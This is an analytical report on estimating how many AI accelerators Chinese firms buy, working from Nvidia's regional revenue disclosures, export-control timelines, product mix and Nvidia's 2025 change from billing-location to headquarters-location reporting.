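# Estimating Chinese firms' purchases of AI accelerators from chip vendors' regional revenue

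## What is being estimated, and how chips reach Chinese buyers

AI accelerators are data-centre chips built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them, and its best-known model is the H100. Nvidia also sells gaming cards and car chips, which are not accelerators in this sense. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which accelerators may go to China, and officials and researchers have wanted to know how many accelerators Chinese companies buy. No vendor publishes that number, but Nvidia and its competitors publish their revenue by region, so analysts estimate the number of chips from the dollar revenue reported for "China".

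ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* recounts how the Chinese business magazine Caijing used Nvidia's revenue from China, $6.16 billion in the first half of 2024, as one guide to how many chips the country's technology firms were buying. Combining this with figures on capital spending, Caijing cautiously estimated that China added 700,000 Nvidia H20 chips over the whole of 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number above one million, more than 40% higher. Caijing replied that most people in the Chinese industry did not believe the higher figure.

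Dividing a vendor's China revenue by the price of one chip can greatly overstate how many of those chips it shipped. For the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $7.88 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. In the same filing, it put licensed shipments of the H200, a close relative of the H100, at less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. Dividing the full $7.88 billion by the price of an H200 would therefore overstate those shipments by a factor of at least 8.8.

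### Four different numbers

The question "How many chips does China have?" is imprecise, and people often answer it with a number for a different question. They cite at least four different quantities.

Official sales are the chips that a vendor sells to Chinese customers in compliance with US export rules. Here, a Chinese firm is one headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong, wherever its subsidiaries and data centres are. Vendors' accounts reflect official sales more directly than other purchases, and analysts know these sales best. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to add up every source of Chinese computing power, puts legal purchases from foreign vendors at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by peak arithmetic speed.) That range is the narrowest of any category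 in the tally.

The number of chips physically in mainland China is a different quantity, because it excludes chips that Chinese firms keep abroad and includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies make themselves. ChinaTalk estimates the smuggled chips at roughly 452,000 H100-equivalents (range 193,500 to 1,345,000), about as many as were bought legally. Domestic chips, mostly Huawei's, add some 904,000. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so including Hong Kong would raise the count by more than all the legal foreign purchases in ChinaTalk's tally.

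Another quantity is the number of chips that Chinese firms own anywhere in the world. This count is based on the parent company's nationality, so it includes a cluster in Johor that belongs to a Beijing firm and excludes a cluster in Shanghai that belongs to a foreign firm.

The last quantity is the computing power that Chinese firms use, including capacity they rent from other owners. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that US export rules still allowed renting American chips in offshore data centres in early 2026. Its own figures cover only chips that firms own. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users access about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which is more than they get from any other source. That figure combines capacity rented from foreigners with clusters that Chinese companies built abroad. It also comes from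 a simulation that uses a multiplier for undiscovered capacity, so it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legal foreign purchases, the part that vendor revenue measures most directly, are about a sixth of the total.

A hypothetical purchase illustrates the differences. In spring 2023, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company orders 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, from a Taiwanese server maker for a data centre in Malaysia. At the time, US restrictions on the H100 covered shipments to China but did not yet apply to Chinese-owned companies in places like Singapore. The subsidiary runs three quarters of the servers for its parent and rents the rest to a bank in Jakarta.

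| Quantity | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official sales to Chinese firms | 0 or 8,000 chips | Nvidia's own customer is Taiwanese; the Chinese buyer comes into view only if the analyst traces the servers onward |
| Chips in mainland China | 0 | The servers stand in Malaysia |
| Chips Chinese firms own anywhere | 8,000 chips | The subsidiary has a Chinese parent |
| Computing power Chinese firms use | 6,000 H100-equivalents | The bank in Jakarta uses the other 2,000 |

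Nvidia would report the revenue from this order under Taiwan if it sorted sales by customers' headquarters, and under the place that received the invoice if it sorted them by billing location. The revenue would appear under China only if Nvidia used billing location and the server maker had its invoices sent there. If a Malaysian company had owned the servers and rented them to the same Chinese firm, Chinese ownership would fall to zero, but Chinese use would be unchanged.

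### From Nvidia to the user

The Taiwanese middleman in that example is typical. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the main manufacturer, and contract firms such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products. The chips then go to what Nvidia calls direct customers. Nvidia's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists several kinds, including server makers, which build the chips into servers and sell them under their own brand or the buyer's; distributors, which resell the chips; and system integrators, which put together whole installations. Some large cloud companies and AI developers also buy from Nvidia directly.

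Indirect customers get Nvidia's products through one of these direct customers. Nvidia's indirect customers include cloud providers, AI developers, ordinary enterprises and public bodies. A cloud provider can be both a direct and an indirect customer, since it may buy some chips from Nvidia and others inside finished servers. Cloud providers also often rent their machines to users who own no chips.

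Nvidia records revenue near the top of this chain, which makes final purchases harder to estimate. It books a sale when it delivers the hardware to its customer, and Epoch AI explains that this customer is often a server maker rather than the company that will run the chips. The final buyer may be in another country, and it pays the server maker's price, which covers processors, memory, a chassis and a margin on top of what Nvidia received. Delivery can also come weeks or months before anyone switches the chips on.

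A great deal of money passes through this layer. In the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to many of the large server makers, accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue, and those headquartered in China accounted for $19.7 billion, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026). One direct customer made up 22% of revenue. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location used in these regional figures.

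At the Chinese end of the chain, Caijing sorted the buyers into three groups, which ChinaTalk relays with their spending for 2024:

- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course for more than 130 billion yuan of capital spending between them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is missing because it is not a listed company and did not disclose a figure.
- State-owned telecom operators: China Mobile and China Telecom planned to put 84.5 billion yuan into computing.
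- Local governments and state-owned enterprises: at least 27.5 billion yuan of projects for AI computing centres by mid-October, on very incomplete data.

Much of this money did not go to Nvidia. Capital spending also pays for land and buildings, and China Mobile alone invited bids for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei chips. Spending totals are therefore useful for checking an estimate based on Nvidia's revenue, but they are a poor substitute for it.

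Chips are also resold inside China. A planner at a leading Chinese technology company said in August 2023 that it had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices that year and had bought scattered stock from small and medium-sized distributors. If a chip had already entered the country through an official sale, reselling it does not increase the number of chips there. An analyst who adds up buyers' purchases could easily count it twice, and one who divides their spending by Nvidia's list price would overestimate the number of chips.

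### The chips and the rules

The estimates mostly concern six Nvidia chips. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 is its much faster successor, and the H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia made the other three for China, weakening them to meet US export rules. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with about the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Nvidia weakened the H20 far more. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, according to ChinaTalk, but it kept a high memory bandwidth, so it is good at running trained models and much worse at training new ones. Nvidia's American rival AMD made a comparable chip for China, the MI308.

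Chinese purchases are easier to estimate for chips made specifically for China. An H20 sale is almost always a sale to China, so the model name identifies Chinese purchases more reliably than regional revenue does. The A100 was sold worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates only that Chinese customers probably bought between 10% and 20% of those sold before the controls. The number of chips purchased can also be a poor guide to their total computing power, because models differ in performance. On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s. The H20s amount to roughly 224,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice the H800s' 116,000, though there were nearly thirteen times as many of them.

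The chips a Chinese firm could lawfully buy depended on the date. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips above certain levels of arithmetic speed and link bandwidth, which stopped ordinary sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia dates the first restrictions on those two chips to August 2022. It brought out the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. In October 2023 the government tightened the limits to cover the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. Nvidia then developed the H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and in August it granted licences for some H20 sales, from which Nvidia earned only about $60 million. In January 2026 the government eased its policy on the H200 and began to review licence applications case by case. Sales under that policy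 reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue in the same quarter was $107.6 billion.

A chip's classification also depends on the dates. An H800 that Nvidia sold to a Chinese firm in September 2023 counts as an official sale. Supplying an identical chip to the same firm through a foreign reseller a year later, without a licence, counts as diversion, which is the movement of chips to China in breach of export rules after a sale to a buyer elsewhere.

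### The estimate in one line

In words, the whole calculation looks like this:

> Accelerators that Chinese firms acquire in a year = the sum over all vendors of (China revenue × accelerator share of that revenue ÷ average selling price ± correction for intermediaries + offshore purchases not yet counted + diverted chips ± correction for timing)

The average selling price is the vendor's revenue per chip across all its sales in the period. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor reports $12 billion for China, that three quarters of it comes from accelerators, and that the average price is $12,000. The first part of the formula then gives 750,000 chips. Chinese firms bought another 80,000 through server makers whose orders the vendor books under other regions, while 30,000 of the chips booked under China went to foreign users, which brings the total to 800,000. Offshore subsidiaries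 bought 50,000 chips not yet counted, and another 100,000 arrived through diversion. The analyst moves 70,000 of the official chips into the following year because they arrived so late in December, which leaves 880,000.

The price is the most doubtful assumption. If each chip sold for $10,000 instead of $12,000, the starting figure would be 900,000, which is 150,000 higher. That difference is larger than any of the corrections that follow.

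Each of the four quantities uses a different set of terms. Leaving out the diverted chips reduces the invented total from 880,000 to 780,000, the estimate of official sales. If the 50,000 offshore chips are the only ones outside the mainland, 830,000 went into mainland China. Chinese firms added the full 880,000 to their holdings worldwide. To get computing power, the analyst multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's H100-equivalent value. If all 880,000 were H20s, they would amount to only about 132,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the computing power Chinese firms use, the analyst then adds the capacity they rent from foreign owners and subtracts what they rent out. Some purchases fit two terms but must be counted only once, such as the Malaysian servers, which went through an intermediary and ended up offshore.

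## Reading the China line in a vendor's accounts

The vendor publishes the first term in the formula, China revenue, but the figure depends on how the vendor assigns sales to countries. Nvidia has published two China figures for its fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025: $17.1 billion and $25.0 billion. Both are valid, because Nvidia assigned the same sales to countries in two different ways. At the invented price of $12,000 a chip, and with no other corrections, the first figure gives 1.43 million chips and the second 2.09 million. The choice of revenue figure alone therefore changes the estimate by 660,000 chips.

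### What the accounting rules require

ASC 280, the US accounting standard for how companies break down their results, requires US companies to publish revenue by country. A company may omit the geographic figures if producing them would be impracticable, but Deloitte's *5.6 Impracticability* calls use of this exception "unusual and infrequent".

A company must report its revenue from customers in its home country and its total revenue from all foreign countries. If revenue from one foreign country is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors, the company must show that country separately. It must also disclose how it assigned revenue to countries. The international standard, IFRS 8, has nearly the same wording, which AASB's *Entity-wide disclosures* reproduces for Australian companies.

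Neither the international nor the American accounting standard prescribes how to attribute revenue to countries. Grant Thornton's *Insights into PFRS 8*, a guide to the Philippine version of the international standard, notes that the rule only requires companies to disclose their method. A vendor can sort its sales by invoice address, delivery address or the customer's nationality, and it can switch methods. According to EY (2026), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, frequently question companies about the adequacy of these country figures. But two vendors can both comply and still publish China figures that should not be added together if they sort their sales differently.

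The rule also sets no percentage at which a country becomes material, so a country can gain or lose its own line. Singapore had its own line in Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025 but no longer does. China has kept its line, even in a quarter when it made up only 4.5% of revenue.

Deloitte's *5.2 Basis of Presentation for Entity-Wide Disclosures* explains that revenue by country should reconcile to the total revenue in the company's accounts. This helps an analyst because, when a vendor changes how it assigns revenue to countries, any revenue it removes from one country must be added to another.

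### Billing, headquarters and shipping location

Billing location is where the vendor sends the invoice, which is where the customer handles its bills. Headquarters location is the home country of the company that buys from the vendor. Shipping location is where the goods are first delivered after leaving the vendor.

Five invented orders, each worth $100 million and each for chips that the export rules allow, show how far apart the answers can be.

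| Order | Billing | Headquarters | Shipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. A Beijing internet company equips a Shanghai data centre and pays through its Singapore office | Singapore | China | China |
| B. The same company equips a data centre in Malaysia and pays from Beijing | China | China | Malaysia |
| C. An American carmaker equips its laboratory in Shanghai and pays from there | China | United States | China |
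| D. A Taiwanese server maker pays and takes delivery in Taipei, then sells the servers to a firm in Shenzhen, which installs them there | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| E. A Chinese server maker pays from Beijing, takes delivery in Hungary and sells the servers to a German bank | China | China | Hungary |

China revenue is $300 million by billing location, $300 million by headquarters location and $200 million by shipping location. The first two totals match only by coincidence, because the billing total includes the carmaker and the headquarters total includes the Shanghai data centre. Chinese firms actually bought $300 million of chips for their own use, in orders A, B and D. The headquarters total includes only two of those orders and wrongly adds order E.

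Of the three bases, headquarters is the best starting point for estimating official sales to Chinese firms, though sales through server makers can make the figure too high or too low. Shipping location is a better starting point for counting chips in mainland China, because it includes orders A and C and misses only the servers that came through Taipei. None of the three shows who uses the computing power.

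The sales a vendor bills to a country can far exceed the value of the goods it delivers there. Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, told lawmakers in February 2025 that Nvidia had attributed 22% of its sales to Singapore in the three months to October 2024, while physical deliveries there came to less than 1% of its revenue (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $35.1 billion, so it billed about $7.7 billion to Singapore and delivered less than $0.4 billion of goods there.

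### Nvidia's change of basis

Nvidia used billing location until the middle of 2025. It switched to headquarters location in its report for the quarter to 26 October 2025, the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Nvidia explained that billing location often reflected a customer's centralised invoicing, while the products almost always went elsewhere. It said headquarters location "provides a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". That reason is fair, but the switch also ended the separate Singapore line at a time of official interest in the company's business there, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026).

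Nvidia also restated earlier periods on the new basis, so fiscal 2025 has two complete sets of figures. The billing figures in the table come from *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page on the data site Bullfincher. The page omits the rest of the world, which is $7.9 billion according to Voronoi (2025) and $7.88 billion by subtraction from Nvidia's total. The headquarters figures come from Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026.

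| Fiscal 2025, $ billion | By billing location | By headquarters | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.26 | 77.48 | +16.22 |
| Taiwan | 20.57 | 23.60 | +3.03 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.11 | 25.05 | +7.94 |
| Singapore | 23.68 | no separate line | −23.68 |
| Other | 7.88 | 4.37 | −3.51 |
| Total | 130.50 | 130.50 | 0.00 |

The three gains add up to $27.19 billion, as do the two losses, so Nvidia's total revenue did not change. Any customers headquartered in Singapore are now counted under "Other", which makes the split between the two losses slightly artificial but doesn't affect their sum. About 60% of the reassigned revenue went to the United States and 29% to China, so the change was mainly a correction for American companies that are billed abroad. Still, China's figure grew by 46%, and its share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 13.1% to 19.2%.

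Nvidia doesn't explain in its notes how it treats subsidiaries, but the table gives a clue. "Other" totals $4.37 billion on the new basis. Even if all of that was billed to Singapore, the remaining $19.3 billion billed there must have come from customers that Nvidia places in the United States, Taiwan or China. Nvidia evidently classifies these sales by the parent company rather than the office it invoices. It is unclear how it classifies joint ventures, or a company that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore.

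The extra $7.94 billion is a net figure. It equals the revenue that came into the China line from Chinese customers invoiced abroad, minus any that left it from foreign customers invoiced in China. If $2 billion left, $9.94 billion must have come in. Chinese-headquartered customers therefore bought at least $7.94 billion through invoices sent outside China. The figure doesn't show where the chips went. For example, the Singapore office in order A was paying for a data centre in Shanghai.

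For fiscal 2024, the original China figure was $10.31 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography*. Nvidia's recast figure is $12.33 billion, which is $2.02 billion, or 20%, higher. The next year, the difference was almost four times as large, though Nvidia's total revenue had only slightly more than doubled. Chinese firms may have bought more for use abroad or just sent more of their invoices to regional offices, and we can't tell which from regional revenue.

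The ratio of China revenue by headquarters to China revenue by billing location changes from year to year, which makes it hard to extend the headquarters series back. Nvidia's annual report covers three years, so its recast figures go back only to fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2023, Bullfincher lists $5.79 billion by billing location. That converts to about $6.9 billion by headquarters at the fiscal 2024 ratio of 1.20, or about $8.5 billion at the fiscal 2025 ratio of 1.46. The true figure could lie outside that range, because the fiscal 2023 ratio need not fall between the other two. An analyst is better off leaving the fiscal 2023 figure on a billing-location basis and marking the break in the series.

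### How a joined series creates a false trend

Measured by headquarters location throughout, Nvidia's China revenue was $12.33 billion in fiscal 2024, $25.05 billion in fiscal 2025 and $19.68 billion in fiscal 2026, so it doubled and then fell by 21%. The figures first published in each year's annual report were $10.31 billion, $17.11 billion and $19.68 billion, which suggest growth of 66% and then 15%. Only the last of these is based on headquarters location, so combining them shows a rise instead of a fall in fiscal 2026, the year the US government began to require a licence for the H20.

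The quarters around the switch have the same problem. In the last report on the old basis, for the quarter to July 2025, sales to customers with a billing location in China were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year before (Fortune, 2025). The next report, which counted by customers' headquarters, put China at $2.97 billion. The July quarter was $3.99 billion on that basis, so revenue fell by 25%, although comparing the two originally reported figures would show a 6% rise.

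Data sites make this mistake automatically. Stock Analysis publishes Nvidia's China revenue over the previous twelve months and updates it each quarter. The right-hand column below adds up Nvidia's quarterly figures by headquarters.

| Twelve months to | Stock Analysis, $ billion | Headquarters basis throughout, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 17.11 | 25.05 |
| July 2025 | 19.24 | 29.60 |
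| October 2025 | 16.80 | 24.44 |
| January 2026 | 19.68 | 19.68 |

The October 2025 figure mixes billing location and headquarters location. To update its total, the site dropped the quarter to October 2024 at its billing value, $5.41 billion, and added the quarter to October 2025 at its headquarters value, $2.97 billion. The other three quarters were still on the billing basis. Three months later the site adopted Nvidia's annual figure, which uses headquarters location throughout. The site's series therefore rises by 17% between October and January, while the consistent series falls by about a fifth. A reader could easily mistake that rise for a recovery in Chinese demand.

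### What "including Hong Kong" does

Nvidia labels the line "China (including Hong Kong)" and does not publish separate figures for the two. On the current basis, the line covers customers headquartered in either place. This report defines Chinese firms the same way, so an estimate of official sales needs no adjustment for Hong Kong. The old billing tables used the same label, so Hong Kong's inclusion does not explain any of the jump from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion.

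The effect of including Hong Kong in the China line changed when the vendor switched from reporting revenue by customers' billing location to reporting it by their headquarters location. A European manufacturer with a purchasing office in Hong Kong used to count as China but now counts as "Other". A distributor with its head office in Hong Kong stays in the China line even if it resells to buyers in Vietnam.

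A China line that includes Hong Kong is not directly comparable with mainland figures such as Chinese customs statistics, which treat Hong Kong as a separate territory. Suppose that $1.5 billion of an $8 billion China line comes from sales to Hong Kong distributors, and that they resell a third of those chips to South-East Asia. Then $0.5 billion of the line is for chips that never reach the mainland, and the vendor's accounts would not show this.

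"Including Hong Kong" also describes the buyers, not the chips' location. The H200s awaiting shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland in November 2026 belong in the China line if Nvidia's direct customers for them have Chinese headquarters, regardless of where the chips are stored.

### The China line since the change

Nvidia's quarterly reports and annual totals now give consistent figures for eight consecutive quarters. There is no separate quarterly report for the last quarter of a fiscal year, so the figures for the two quarters ending in January are the full-year total minus the first nine months.

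| Quarter to | China revenue by headquarters, $ million | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 October 2024 | 8,142 | 23.2% |
| 26 January 2025 | 7,818 | 19.9% |
| 27 April 2025 | 9,659 | 21.9% |
| 27 July 2025 | 3,985 | 8.5% |
| 26 October 2025 | 2,973 | 5.2% |
| 25 January 2026 | 3,060 | 4.5% |
| 26 April 2026 | 4,550 | 5.6% |
| 26 July 2026 | 7,880 | 8.2% |

The last two rows belong to fiscal 2027. China revenue was down 53% from a year earlier in the April quarter and up 98% in the July quarter. The July increase looks stronger than it is because the July 2025 quarter was very weak. Fortune reported that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter. Over the half-year, China revenue was $12.43 billion, down 9% from $13.64 billion a year earlier.

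The strong recovery in Nvidia's China revenue since October 2025 is poor evidence that Chinese firms were buying more accelerators under licence. Nvidia had earned nothing from licensed H200 sales when it filed its report for the April 2026 quarter, yet its China revenue for that quarter was $4.55 billion. Licensed H200s were only a small part of China revenue in the July quarter. China revenue also includes networking equipment, gaming cards and products that Chinese server makers buy for customers outside China.

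Nvidia changed its wording again in the July 2026 report, which assigns revenue by the headquarters of "direct customers" rather than "customers". The new wording is more exact, but figures for the first half of fiscal 2026 show that the method is the same. The new report puts China revenue for that period at $13,644 million. Under the earlier wording, Nvidia reported $16,617 million for the first nine months and $2,973 million for the third quarter, which also leaves $13,644 million for the first half. The figures for the United States and Taiwan match to the million as well.

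Nvidia's headline results for the quarter to 25 October 2026 give worldwide revenue of $115.8 billion but no regional table. Betz's figure of $2.4 billion for H200 sales under the licensing policy gives a rough minimum for the China line, if the direct customers were headquartered in China. This minimum excludes every other product, so it should not go into the series as the China figure.

For the following quarter, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption covers accelerators, so the China line could still include revenue from other products. The quarter also has fourteen weeks instead of the usual thirteen. If China revenue came to $7.88 billion again, that would be equivalent to $7.32 billion over thirteen weeks, a 7% fall in weekly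 sales.

### A checklist for the footnotes

1. Find the sentence above the regional table that states the basis, and write the basis beside every figure taken from the table. Check whether "customer" means the direct customer.

2. Take earlier years from the newest report, and look for the word "recast". If there is no such footnote, compare last year's figure in the new report with the same figure in last year's report. They should be identical.

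3. Add up the regions. Stock Analysis shows US revenue of $19.94 billion for fiscal 2025, when the original figure was $61.26 billion. Its five columns come to $89.2 billion against Nvidia's total of $130.5 billion, so the addition exposes the error at once.

4. Work out the last quarter by subtraction. opencapital.sh's *United States — Revenue* gives $37.40 billion for the final quarter of fiscal 2026, which is the annual figure divided by four, and reports a decline. Subtraction gives $51.86 billion, a large increase. The same shortcut would turn China's $3.06 billion into $4.92 billion.

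5. Subtract only figures on the same basis. Taking the recast nine months of fiscal 2025 ($17.23 billion) from the original full year ($17.11 billion) leaves China with negative revenue for the fourth quarter. Most mixtures give a less absurd answer and are harder to notice.

6. Read the region names. Bullfincher lists Taiwan as "Taiwan, Province of China", so a program that adds every row containing "China" would report $37.68 billion for fiscal 2025.

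7. Recalculate percentages. Bullfincher puts China at 27.47% for fiscal 2023, apparently because it leaves "Other" out of the total. The share of Nvidia's whole revenue was about 21%.

8. Check the dates and the number of weeks. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) covers the quarter to 27 April 2025, which is in fiscal 2026, but the cover sheet that a filing service added has "Fiscal Year 01/25". Fiscal 2025 and 2026 both had 52 weeks.

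9. Look for footnotes that have gone missing. Nvidia attached an estimate of where Taiwanese customers' products end up to its regional table for fiscal 2026, and left it off the tables for the next two quarters.

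## Separating accelerators from everything else sold to Chinese customers

Nvidia's reported China revenue includes sales of accelerators, gaming cards, workstation graphics, car chips, networking equipment and software. In fiscal 2026 this revenue was $19.7 billion, of which less than $5 billion came from H20 accelerators. An analyst who treated all of it as H20 sales would estimate about four times as many H20s as Nvidia actually sold.

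Nvidia publishes one table of revenue by region and another by product, but none that combines them. Nvidia's worldwide product table looks like this:

| Worldwide revenue, $ million | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre compute | 38,950 | 102,196 | 162,361 |
| Data-centre networking | 8,575 | 12,990 | 31,376 |
| Gaming | 10,447 | 11,350 | 16,042 |
| Workstation graphics | 1,553 | 1,878 | 3,191 |
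| Cars | 1,091 | 1,694 | 2,349 |
| Other | 306 | 389 | 619 |
| Total | 60,922 | 130,497 | 215,938 |

The compute row is the closest match to accelerator sales. It also includes some software and cloud services, but Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95% to 99% of it. The networking row covers the switches and cables that connect chips into a cluster. Analysts have three ways to estimate how much of the China revenue belongs in the compute row.

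### Applying the company-wide share to China

The simplest method assumes that Chinese customers buy the same mix of products as everyone else:

> China accelerator revenue = China revenue × (worldwide compute revenue ÷ worldwide revenue)

Compute was 75% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, so the formula gives $14.8 billion for China. The whole data-centre business, which includes networking, was 90% of revenue, and using that share gives $17.7 billion. Both results are more than three times Nvidia's H20 sales to China that year. At the invented price of $12,000 a chip, $14.8 billion would be 1.23 million accelerators, while the H20 sales would be about 390,000.

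Applying a vendor's worldwide product mix to its China revenue fails when export rules stop accelerator sales but still allow gaming cards, because the Chinese mix no longer resembles the worldwide one. The estimate also rises when accelerator sales boom outside China. Compute rose from 64% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024 to 75% in fiscal 2026, so with a constant $10 billion of China revenue, estimated accelerator purchases would rise by $1.1 billion even if Chinese customers bought the same products in both years.

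Since the start of fiscal 2027, the product table in Nvidia's quarterly reports has not separated compute from networking, so the only share available is the cruder one for data-centre revenue as a whole. That share was 93% of total revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Multiplying China revenue of $7.88 billion by 93% gives $7.3 billion, but licensed H200 shipments in that quarter were below $0.9 billion.

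The company-wide share is most useful for periods when Chinese customers could buy accelerators freely and Nvidia disclosed nothing better.

### Using management's statements about China

Nvidia's executives have sometimes given China's share of data-centre revenue directly. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said it was a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter to January 2024 and suggested a similar share for the following quarter (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*). The share had been as high as 25% before the US government tightened its export rules in October 2023. Epoch AI uses 19% for the period when Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800.

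These statements are a better guide than the company-wide share because they describe Chinese customers' own purchases. They also exclude gaming and car chips, but they still include networking, which made up 18% of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2024. If China accounted for 19% of $10 billion in data-centre revenue, that would be $1.9 billion. About $1.6 billion of this would be compute if networking made up the same 18% of Chinese purchases.

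Rounding matters more when the share is low. "Mid-single-digit" could mean 4% to 6%, and 6% implies 50% more chips than 4%. Shares also go out of date quickly. Applying 19% to all of fiscal 2024's data-centre revenue would give $9.0 billion, but the share had fallen to around 5% by the last quarter.

Lim's report also doesn't explain whether Kress used "China" to mean where customers were invoiced, where they were headquartered or where the goods were sent. Nvidia's statement about the July 2026 quarter is clearer because it refers to "shipments" to China, which means destination. But the regional table uses customers' headquarters, so subtracting one from the other doesn't necessarily leave only products other than accelerators.

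### Using revenue stated for a China-specific chip

If Nvidia publishes revenue for a chip that it sells only in China, the analyst can ignore the regional table. Nvidia (2025) did this for the quarter to April 2025, when H20 sales were $4.6 billion. This is the best evidence available for any quarter, though the same announcement contains other H20 figures that are easy to mistake for sales:

- $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship in that quarter
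- a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments
- about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue that Nvidia expected to lose in the following quarter

None of these sums represents chips that Chinese firms received.

The method assumes that nobody outside China buys the chip. This was nearly true of the H20, but AlphaStreet's transcript of a 2025 earnings call records about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China in the quarter to July 2025. Epoch AI puts that sale at about $500 million and considers it negligible over the chip's lifetime. It matters more in an estimate for fiscal 2026 alone, because $650 million was about 12% of H20 revenue that year.

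This method also assumes that the named chip was the only accelerator Chinese customers bought, and it requires the vendor to publish revenue for that chip. Epoch AI knows of no revenue breakdown for the A800 or H800, so an estimate for 2023 cannot start this way.

### What made up the $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026

Nvidia's H20 sales to China almost stopped after the first quarter. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that no H20s went to Chinese customers in the second quarter. Nvidia called its third-quarter H20 sales "insignificant". By its November 2025 filing, it had earned only about $50 million under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The total eventually reached about $60 million, which the table below divides between the last two quarters.

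| Quarter to | China revenue by headquarters, $ billion | H20 sales to China | Remainder | Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres | Remainder as a share of that revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 9.66 | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.95 | 102% |
| July 2025 | 3.99 | 0.00 | 3.99 | 5.65 | 71% |
| October 2025 | 2.97 | 0.05 | 2.92 | 5.79 | 50% |
| January 2026 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 3.05 | 5.81 | 52% |
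| Fiscal 2026 | 19.68 | 4.66 | 15.02 | 22.20 | 68% |

That leaves $15.0 billion to explain.

Gaming, workstation and car chips probably make up a large part of the remainder. Nvidia's direct customers include companies that build its chips into graphics cards. If such a company has its headquarters in China, its purchases count as China revenue even when it sells the cards in Europe. China's share of Nvidia's revenue from these chips could therefore be much larger than its share of the world's gamers.

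Products outside data centres can't explain the whole remainder, which in the April 2025 quarter was larger than Nvidia's worldwide revenue from those products. Chinese customers must also have bought some data-centre products besides H20s.

The filings give a rough range for Chinese customers' purchases of products outside data centres. The remainder was smallest in the October 2025 quarter, at 50% of worldwide revenue outside data centres, so Chinese customers' share of that revenue was at most 50%. If their share was no higher in the rest of fiscal 2026, they bought at most $11.2 billion of these products that year. Fiscal 2024 suggests a lower figure. Subtracting 19% of that year's data-centre revenue from the $12.3 billion reported for China leaves $3.3 billion, or 25% of worldwide revenue outside data centres. The same share in fiscal 2026 would be $5.6 billion.

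Nvidia sold 19 cents of networking worldwide for every dollar of compute in fiscal 2026. At that ratio, $4.66 billion of H20s would have come with $0.9 billion of networking. Chinese customers may also have bought networking for clusters they already had. If they accounted for 9% of Nvidia's networking revenue, as they did of its total revenue, they spent $2.9 billion on networking.

Software and cloud services account for little of the revenue from Chinese customers. Even if they made up 5% of worldwide compute revenue, the top of Epoch AI's range, a 9% Chinese share of that would be only $0.7 billion.

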